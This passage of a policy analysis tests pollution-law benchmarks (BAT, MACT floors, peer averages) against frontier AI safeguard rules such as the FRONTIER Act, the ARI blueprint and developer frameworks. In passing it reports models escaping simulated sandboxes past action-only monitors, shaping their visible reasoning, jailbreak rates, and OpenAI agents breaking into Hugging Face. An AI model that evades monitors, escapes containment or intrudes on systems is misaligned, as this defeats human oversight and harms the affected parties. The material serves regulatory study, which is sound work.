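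The regulator would draw on developers' commitments, government analysis, independent research and inspection results. ARI rejects "averaging industry custom or defaulting to industry best practices." If a developer shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the regulator could require it of every developer. As with kilns, a developer might therefore hide an improvement that it did not want to adopt across all its models. The regulator could also demand more than any developer has yet done.

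Under ARI's scheme, the regulator could relax a technical requirement if a better method made it unnecessary, but it could never reduce the public's margin of safety below a level already set. None of the four pollution benchmarks has such a rule, so EPA could return power plants to their looser 2012 limits. ARI's whole scheme, including this rule, would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

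The blueprint does not explain how the regulator should weigh cost. It covers only companies that can presumably pay, and requires development or deployment to stop while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. ARI also reports that the Trump administration has regularly prevented the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If so, developers already face a federal standard but cannot know what its benchmark is.

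### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to a federal safeguard duty. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July. Its duties vary by company size.

A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must publish and follow a safety framework, and an auditor checks each year that it does. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, compares the auditor's check to a professor glancing at an essay to see that it is complete, and the verification organization's to a professor working through the essay's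 arguments.

King also notes that a company with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the adequacy review, because the bill applies it only to companies that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. He would apply it to companies that meet either one.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, without reference to other developers. This cost-benefit test applies to the whole model rather than to each additional safeguard. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. A safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected damage, so a developer that left it out would fail Hand's negligence formula. Under the bill's definition, the model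 would pass without the safeguard because its benefits already outweigh the risk, and a more useful model could pass with even weaker safeguards.

The bill would let officials correct this. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Each framework would also have to include an explanation of how it incorporates "widely-accepted" best practices. But the bill does not specify how strict the minimum should be or whose practice it should reflect, so the under secretary could base it on the leading developer's practice, on common practice or on neither.

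How well the adequacy test works would depend heavily on the verifiers. Each developer chooses its own verifier, which King expects to reward competence and efficiency, but it could also reward leniency. The main protection is that a verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That penalty may come only after a failure. ARI would avoid the problem by not letting private verifiers decide whether a framework is adequate.

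The bill uses a different test for emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. A developer could not defend itself simply by showing that its safeguards were as good as its rivals'. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law it means.

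The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month, with new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, three other representatives released an outline for separate AI safety legislation.

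### How much developers differ

A benchmark based on the best developers matters only if some are better than others and a regulator can tell which. Two groups have tried to compare them. The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade eight companies for its December 2025 AI Safety Index, using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored five companies on how well they manage risk.

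| Company | Future of Life Institute grade | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Z.ai | D | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | D | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Not rated |

Both groups ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagreed about whether Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta. Neither group thought the leaders were doing well. If these scores are roughly right, a rule that made every company match Anthropic would improve most companies' practices but still leave them far short of what the raters wanted.

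The scores are weak evidence about the safeguards themselves. The raters relied mainly on what companies had published, though the index also used a survey, and they graded policies and governance along with technical measures. A company could raise its score by publishing more, even if its models were just as easy to misuse. The ratings also predate the models released in 2026. Both groups campaign for stronger AI safety measures, so their choice of indicators reflects a view about what companies should do.

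### Policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' policies use rivals as a benchmark in a way that can lower the standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

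Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. They also committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on. Time magazine reported that in the new policy Anthropic promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

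That argument is strongest for misuse. If a rival's unprotected model already gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, blocking the same instructions in another model may prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each model adds its own danger. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 3.9 percent with four of these models and 4.9 percent with all five, so the last developer to relax its safeguards adds almost as much risk as the first.

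State laws such as SB 53 do not prevent this kind of retreat. They require a developer to follow its published framework, but if that framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival weakens its own, the developer can lawfully weaken them. However, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from already public information only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not use that exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

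### The nearest pollution benchmarks

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026. Unlike both MACT floors, none of the rules derives a minimum from the measured results of the best performers.

| Rule and status | Whose practice sets the level | Who decides | Role of cost | Nearest pollution benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law, in force | Nobody's alone; common practice is evidence | Judge or jury | Weighed against the harm a precaution would prevent | None, though the cost test resembles BPT's |
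| EU Code, frameworks and evaluations; voluntary, in use | The forefront of research and practice | Developer, then the AI Office | No general affordability test | BAT |
| EU Code, safeguards; voluntary, in use | Best practice or better, as the risk requires | Developer, then the AI Office | Effort depends mainly on risk | None; closer to a harm-based standard |
| California's SB 53, in force | The developer's own | Developer; the state enforces its promises | Left to the developer | None |
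| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | The developer's own | Developer; the state enforces its promises | Left to the developer | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, proposal | The developer's own, with "appropriate" undefined | Developer, with audits and federal testing | Not specified | None |
| ARI's blueprint, proposal | Nobody's alone; the best feasible practice informs the minimum | Federal regulator | Not specified | BAT in part, with an added ban on weakening |
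| FRONTIER Act, large developers; bill | The developer's own, above a federal minimum | Developer and federal official | Not specified | None |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers; bill | Nobody's; the model's benefits must outweigh its risk | Licensed verifier, under federal supervision | The model's benefits count, not the cost of the next safeguard | None |

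## Testing the pollution benchmarks on AI safeguards

Few authors have applied environmental technology standards to AI, and the closest work is general. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compares regulating AI to regulating air or water in PYMNTS's *Why Regulating AI Is Like Regulating Air or Water, Says UPenn Professor*. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) looks for lessons in the safety laws of the industrial revolution. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists "best available technology" among the tests a regulator might use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. No published work appears to set out what BPT, BAT or a MACT floor would require of AI developers. The arguments below are therefore reconstructed from the logic of pollution law and are not positions these authors hold.

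### Six developers and one test

In a hypothetical industry, six developers sell access to similar models. A regulator runs the same 500 attacks against each model. Each attack is a prompt written to get dangerous help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The developers' safeguards let through 2, 4, 5, 12, 30 and 60 percent of the attacks.

| Benchmark | Limit (percent let through) | Developers that must improve | Limit if the leader slips from 2 to 5 |
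|---|---|---|---|
| Single best | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Average of the best three | 3.7 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Median | 8.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Average of the best five | 10.6 | 3 | 11.2 |
| Average of all six | 18.8 | 2 | 19.3 |

For categories with fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act bases its standard on the average of the best five. Here that rule is laxer than the median, because the fifth-best developer lets through 30 percent, which accounts for 6 of the average's 10.6 points. Both rules would require the same three developers to improve, but only to 10.6 percent under the best-five rule, compared with 8.5 percent under the median.

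The single-best rule is the strictest and the least stable. If the leading developer worsens from 2 percent to 5 percent, the developer at 4 percent becomes the best and the limit doubles from 2 percent to 4 percent, while the limit based on the best five developers hardly changes.

Chance also matters more at such low rates. The leader let through 10 attacks out of 500. On a fresh set of similar attacks, a rival with equally good safeguards would let through more than 10, and so fail, about two times in five. For that rival to pass 99 times out of 100, the regulator would have to allow 18 attacks, or 3.6 percent. With this allowance, the limit based on the single best performer is almost the same as the average of the best three.

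### Making everyone match the leader

The case for the single-best rule has three premises. The first is that someone who wants help with a weapon can try all six models and use whichever complies, so the weakest model on sale largely determines how safe the public is. The second is that the leader's 2 percent shows what a developer can achieve while still selling a useful product, and the third is that the other five can do the same. If all three are true, any looser limit would permit a weaker model that attackers could find and use. Under the best-five rule, that model could let through 10.6 percent.

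The second premise is the most doubtful. A developer can get a low score by refusing every question about chemistry, or by selling a model that knows little chemistry. Neither would help its rivals, just as one brick kiln's clean clay does not help other kilns cut their emissions. The regulator could also test how often each model refuses harmless questions, and disqualify a leader that refuses too many.

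The regulator would then have to judge the attack rate and the refusal rate together. EPA can take its soot limit from one boiler and its carbon monoxide limit from another, because an owner can usually install both controls. But a stricter AI filter tends to block more questions that are harmless. If the regulator combined the lowest attack rate from one developer with the lowest refusal rate from another, it might set a pair of limits that nobody could meet.

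The regulator could deal with the instability by never loosening the limit, much as ARI's blueprint would protect the public's existing margin of safety. A careless leader could then not relax the standard for everyone. However, if the next generation of models is harder to protect, even a careful leader may be unable to stay at 2 percent. The regulator would then have to either loosen the limit or keep the new models off the market.

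### Averaging the best few

A standard based on the average performance of the best developers is less likely to reflect a fluke than one based on a single developer, and it prevents any one company from setting the standard for its rivals. Both advantages depend on a group large enough to limit each member's influence and selective enough to leave out poor performers.

The AI industry is probably too small to have a distinct group of best performers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US companies at five to ten. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies, from several countries, that have published policies on severe risks. Even with twelve companies, the best five would make up 42 percent of the industry.

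In a group this small, the company with the most to gain from a loose limit can also do the most to loosen it, because a poor performer can move the average more than the leader can. If the developer at 30 percent got worse and let through 50 percent, the best-five limit would rise from 10.6 to 14.6 percent. If it improved to 12 percent, the limit would fall to 7 percent, making its own target harder to meet.

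Averaging only the best three developers solves that problem, because developers outside that group can't affect the limit. But the resulting limit of 3.7 percent is nearly as strict as the one set by the single best developer, and the second- and third-best developers would both fail to meet it.

Another option is to count models instead of companies, as EPA counts kilns rather than their owners. If each of the six developers offered five models, the total of 30 would be enough for the Clean Air Act's 12 percent rule, and the average of the best four would set the limit. All four might belong to the leading developer, and the limit would then be that developer's own average.

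### A floor with a stricter second step

Under the MACT program, regulators first set a floor without considering cost, then consider cost in deciding whether to set a stricter standard. This two-step approach suits an industry in which some safeguards are well proven and others are not. In the example, the regulator might set the floor at the median of 8.5 percent and then examine whether everyone could afford to reach 4 percent.

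This design avoids problems with open-ended duties. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objects that under a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible," a developer can always add one more measure, so the cost has no clear limit, and that companies may weigh costs secretly while pretending not to. With a numerical floor, developers know when they have done enough to comply, and the argument about cost takes place openly in the second step.

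A proper cost test needs an estimate of harm, which technology standards are supposed to make unnecessary. EPA could compare rules by their cost per ton of toxic metal removed. A regulator could calculate the cost per blocked attack just as easily, but blocking a thousand attacks might prevent no harm or might prevent a catastrophe. The best response is to borrow from BAT and consider only whether developers can afford the safeguard and how much it interferes with ordinary use. That would be workable, but it could make developers pay for safeguards that achieve little.

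Some effective safeguards now need little extra computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In one test, they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a redesigned system that added only about 1 percent to the computing and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

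For a developer that spent $1 billion a year on running its models, the first system would have cost about $237 million and the second about $10 million. A regulator using a cost test in early 2025 might have rejected a safeguard that was easily affordable a year later, so it would have to repeat the test often. These figures come from one company and cover one kind of safeguard. They do not include the cost of protecting model weights from a well-funded thief or monitoring large numbers of AI agents.

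### New models and old ones

The Clean Air Act holds new plants to a stricter standard on the assumption that good controls are easier to design in than to add later. This is partly true for AI, since developers can train a model to resist attacks before releasing it.

But many safeguards are just as easy to add later. A classifier works outside the model, so a developer can put it in front of an old model as well as a new one. Better security at a data center protects every model stored there. The main exception is a model whose weights the developer has published. The developer can't recall the copies or make anyone use a filter, so a standard set after publication would come too late.

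In the example, new models could let through no more than 2 percent of attacks, while existing ones could let through 10.6 percent. Attackers would use the older models if those were capable enough for their purposes. Supporters of separate limits could reply that older models soon stop mattering, because equally capable ones become available without protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that is typical, protecting an older model does little to stop misuse once open-weight models match it, but a strict limit on new models still allows some months to prepare.

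#### What would count as new

Under a rule like the one for boilers, a model would count as new if work on it began after the regulator proposed the standard. Suppose a regulator took two years to finish an AI rule, and each developer replaced its model every four months. By the time the rule took effect, every model on sale would be new, and the average-based standard for existing models would apply to almost nothing. If the regulator revised the rule every year, models could move into the existing group at each revision, but existing plants can get up to three years to comply, and most models would be replaced before then.

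Developers also change their models between replacements. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, outperformed other leading models because it received extra training after the main training run and spent time "thinking" before it answered. The same model often does better with more thinking time. They also raise the cases of models that keep learning while in use and models that help design their successors. Wherever the law draws the line, a developer that wants the easier standard has a reason to call a major change an update.

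The regulator could start with a legal definition and adjust it as developers' methods change. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can update its own definition far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, although a statute is harder to challenge in court. ARI would have the duty begin when a company starts using a model internally, since a model can be dangerous before the public can use it.

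Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating large developers to regulating particular models, and suggest using annual spending on research or computing to decide which companies the law covers. Under such a benchmark, the "source" would be the company, and everything it runs could face the same limit. That would remove the argument over which models count as new, but it would also remove the split between new and existing models.

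### Measuring something that attackers try to defeat

A monitor in a smokestack can measure what comes out. Unlike smoke, people who attack AI models look for ways around the controls. A test using a fixed set of 500 attacks measures how well safeguards resist those attacks, but it becomes less informative as attackers invent new ones.

Developers can also tune their safeguards to the test. Suppose the developer at 30 percent lowered its score to 3 percent this way, while still letting through 30 percent of unfamiliar attacks. The best-five limit would fall from 10.6 to 5.2. The developer at 12 percent would then have to cut its rate by more than half to meet a limit that its rival met only on the test. The single-best limit would change only if a developer tuned its score below 2 percent, and that one misleading score would then set the limit for the whole industry.

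The regulator could keep the attacks secret and change them every year, but a score of 2 percent might then mean something different each time. To keep scores comparable, it could test all the developers in the same round and calculate the limit from that round alone, although developers would not know their target in advance.

A regulator could also measure how much work an attack takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, describes how AISI's testers tried to find a "universal jailbreak," a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Because human testers can change tactics, this is closer to a real attack than a fixed list of prompts. But the result depends on the testers' skill, so a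 regulator would need similar teams to put similar effort into testing each developer.

Safeguards that watch what AI agents do are even harder to benchmark because the agents are changing. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. They have also become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

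Pollution standards assume that a well-maintained filter will work about as well next year as it does now. But an AI monitor may become less effective even if its owner maintains it perfectly, because the model it monitors has changed. If the misuse safeguards in the example weakened in this way and the best five developers' rates all rose by half, a recalculated best-five limit would loosen from 10.6 percent to 15.9 percent.

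### Whether rivals can copy the leader

A benchmark is fairer if other companies can use the methods that produced it. AI safeguards are easier to adopt than clean clay, since software is easy to copy and companies can put similar filters around different models. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) would require large developers to release scaled-down versions of their models so that outsiders can work on safety without access to the originals. They argue that safety methods developed on small models also work well on larger ones. If they are right, rivals could learn a good deal about the leader's safeguards from a small model.

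But some safeguards do not transfer between business models. A developer that runs its own model can filter every request, but one that publishes its weights can't, much as a brick kiln with no sewer can't use a wet scrubber. The regulator could put open-weight models in their own subcategory, where they would be compared only with one another, or hold them to the same limit as other models, which might prevent their release. Subcategories in pollution law usually rest on physical differences that an owner can't easily change, whereas a developer could choose to publish its weights to get an easier standard.

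Companies also have reasons to keep their methods secret. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That evidence was about research speed rather than safeguards, but the two can overlap. AI companies also have a motive for secrecy that kiln owners lack, because a detailed description of a classifier may help an attacker avoid it, while the manual for a smokestack filter does not help anyone defeat the filter.

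Khan suggests that developers file complete versions of their safety reports confidentially with the regulator, which could judge whether the public versions leave out too much. The regulator could also calculate a benchmark from confidential filings. Rivals would learn the number they had to meet but not how the leader had met it. EPA, by contrast, normally describes its model technology in public. If the leader's method is secret, its result is weaker evidence that other developers can reach the same level, so the regulator would have a stronger reason to give them more time.

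A regulator that relied on published material could also misidentify the best performer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in important parts of the industry. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misaligned models in an internal Anthropic report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

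### Many small harms or one large one

For most pollutants, the damage grows with the total amount that people breathe or drink. An average-based standard suits that kind of harm because large reductions at the dirtiest plants do a lot of good, even if those plants don't match the cleanest one.

Some misuse of AI works the same way. Suppose criminals send equal numbers of fraud requests to all six developers, and 18.8 percent get through. If the three worst developers cut their rates to the best-five limit of 10.6 percent and the others stayed where they were, the overall share would fall to 7.1 percent. The limit would prevent more than three-fifths of the successful requests, even though it is laxer than the median.

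The calculation changes if one success can do enormous damage, because a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. At 10.6 percent per attempt, at least one success is almost certain. Real attempts are not independent. A developer may ban the attacker after a few failures, but once someone finds a universal jailbreak, later attempts may succeed nearly every time.

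For severe misuse, raising the standard from the average of the best performers to the single best performer delays an attacker but does not stop one. A developer can gain more protection by noticing repeated attempts, checking who its customers are and fixing weaknesses quickly. The share of attacks that get through a fixed test does not measure any of these. A standard for severe misuse would need to measure how the whole system responds to a persistent attacker over days or weeks.

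The same concern applies to loss of control and to theft of model weights. A company that prevents 98 percent of attempts to steal its weights still loses them the first time an attempt succeeds. Comparing annual averages makes little sense when the regulator is trying to prevent a single event.

### When the best developer is not good enough

The UK announcement on AISI's 2025 report supports part of the case for a peer benchmark. Protection varied across companies, so requiring the weaker ones to catch up would probably help. But AISI found ways to bypass every system it tested, so a company could match the best safeguards available and still be vulnerable.

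Monitoring may not yet have an established best practice to copy. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness as poorly understood. In October the institute proposed working with developers to establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk.

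When pollution control is inadequate across a whole industry, the Clean Water Act lets EPA base the industry's standard on technology used in another one. The same approach could work for securing model weights, because banks, armed forces and intelligence agencies have long protected valuable files. It is much less promising for monitoring AI agents, since no older industry has had to supervise large numbers of them.

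If no safeguard is good enough, a developer can still limit who uses a model, remove its access to tools or not release it. The standard could depend on whether these measures count in the comparison. A developer that sells only to vetted customers may let through almost no attacks, and under a single-best rule its rivals might have to restrict access too. The rivals would object that they sell a different product. That objection is reasonable if the standard is meant to compare filters, but not if it is meant to keep dangerous help away from attackers.

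### Limiting the risk instead

None of the four models determines whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe a more direct approach, a risk threshold, which limits how likely and severe a harm may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year.

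The main advantage is that the required safeguards depend on what the model can do. Suppose the law limits the chance of catastrophe from one developer's model to one in 1,000 a year, and 20 capable groups each make one serious attempt a year to misuse it. If each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 1 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the developer can let through only 0.5 percent of attempts. None of the six developers meets that limit. If the model is less helpful to attackers, so that each such attempt has only a 0.1 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the developer can let through 5 percent, and three of the six would pass. The single-best rule would set the limit at 2 percent in both cases, which is too lax for the first model and stricter than necessary for the second.

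The calculation depends on figures that nobody can estimate well, especially the chance that a successful attempt ends in catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable and that a risk threshold could encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for now.

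Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk, but experts can still disagree about whether a model has reached one. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed this time that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

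The October review on misalignment is the most relevant to peer benchmarks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to its models' limited capabilities, rather than to its safeguards or training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a rule that made every developer copy Anthropic's safeguards would not reproduce the main reason the risk was low. The rule would also give no warning when models became too capable for that reason to hold.

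#### Replacing the peer benchmark or backing it up

A regulator could drop the peer comparison and rely on a risk limit alone. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends something close to this for the early years of regulation. It proposes starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and having regulators closely oversee how companies apply them. More specific rules would come later, because many safety practices are still immature and regulators are better placed to judge a company's approach than to design one. When Congress moved from harm-based to technology-based standards in 1972 and 1990, many of the necessary controls already existed, whereas several of the important controls for AI are still experimental.

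Another argument for a limit that the public sets is democratic. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, warn that relying too heavily on industry for technical standards leaves private companies to make choices about values. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) A peer benchmark leaves those choices to companies even if a government agency calculates it. If the best developer lets through 2 percent of attacks because a stricter filter would annoy its customers, a single-best rule makes that commercial decision public policy.

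The case against relying on risk alone comes from EPA's slow progress on hazardous air pollutants before 1990, when the agency had to justify each limit and companies could keep polluting in the meantime. An AI law could avoid some of that delay by making developers show that a model's risk is acceptable before they release it. But a developer that writes its own estimate may understate the risk, and a regulator with few experts may be unable to prove the estimate wrong.

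A peer benchmark would limit the damage from a bad risk estimate. A developer that claimed its model was almost harmless would still have to match the safeguards its rivals had shown to be practical. The risk limit would cover cases where every developer has similar but inadequate safeguards. The Clean Air Act also combines a peer benchmark with a risk check, but the residual risk review comes last. That order is tolerable when the danger is extra years of exposure to a pollutant. If a model could cause irreversible harm within months of release, the regulator would have to check the risk first.
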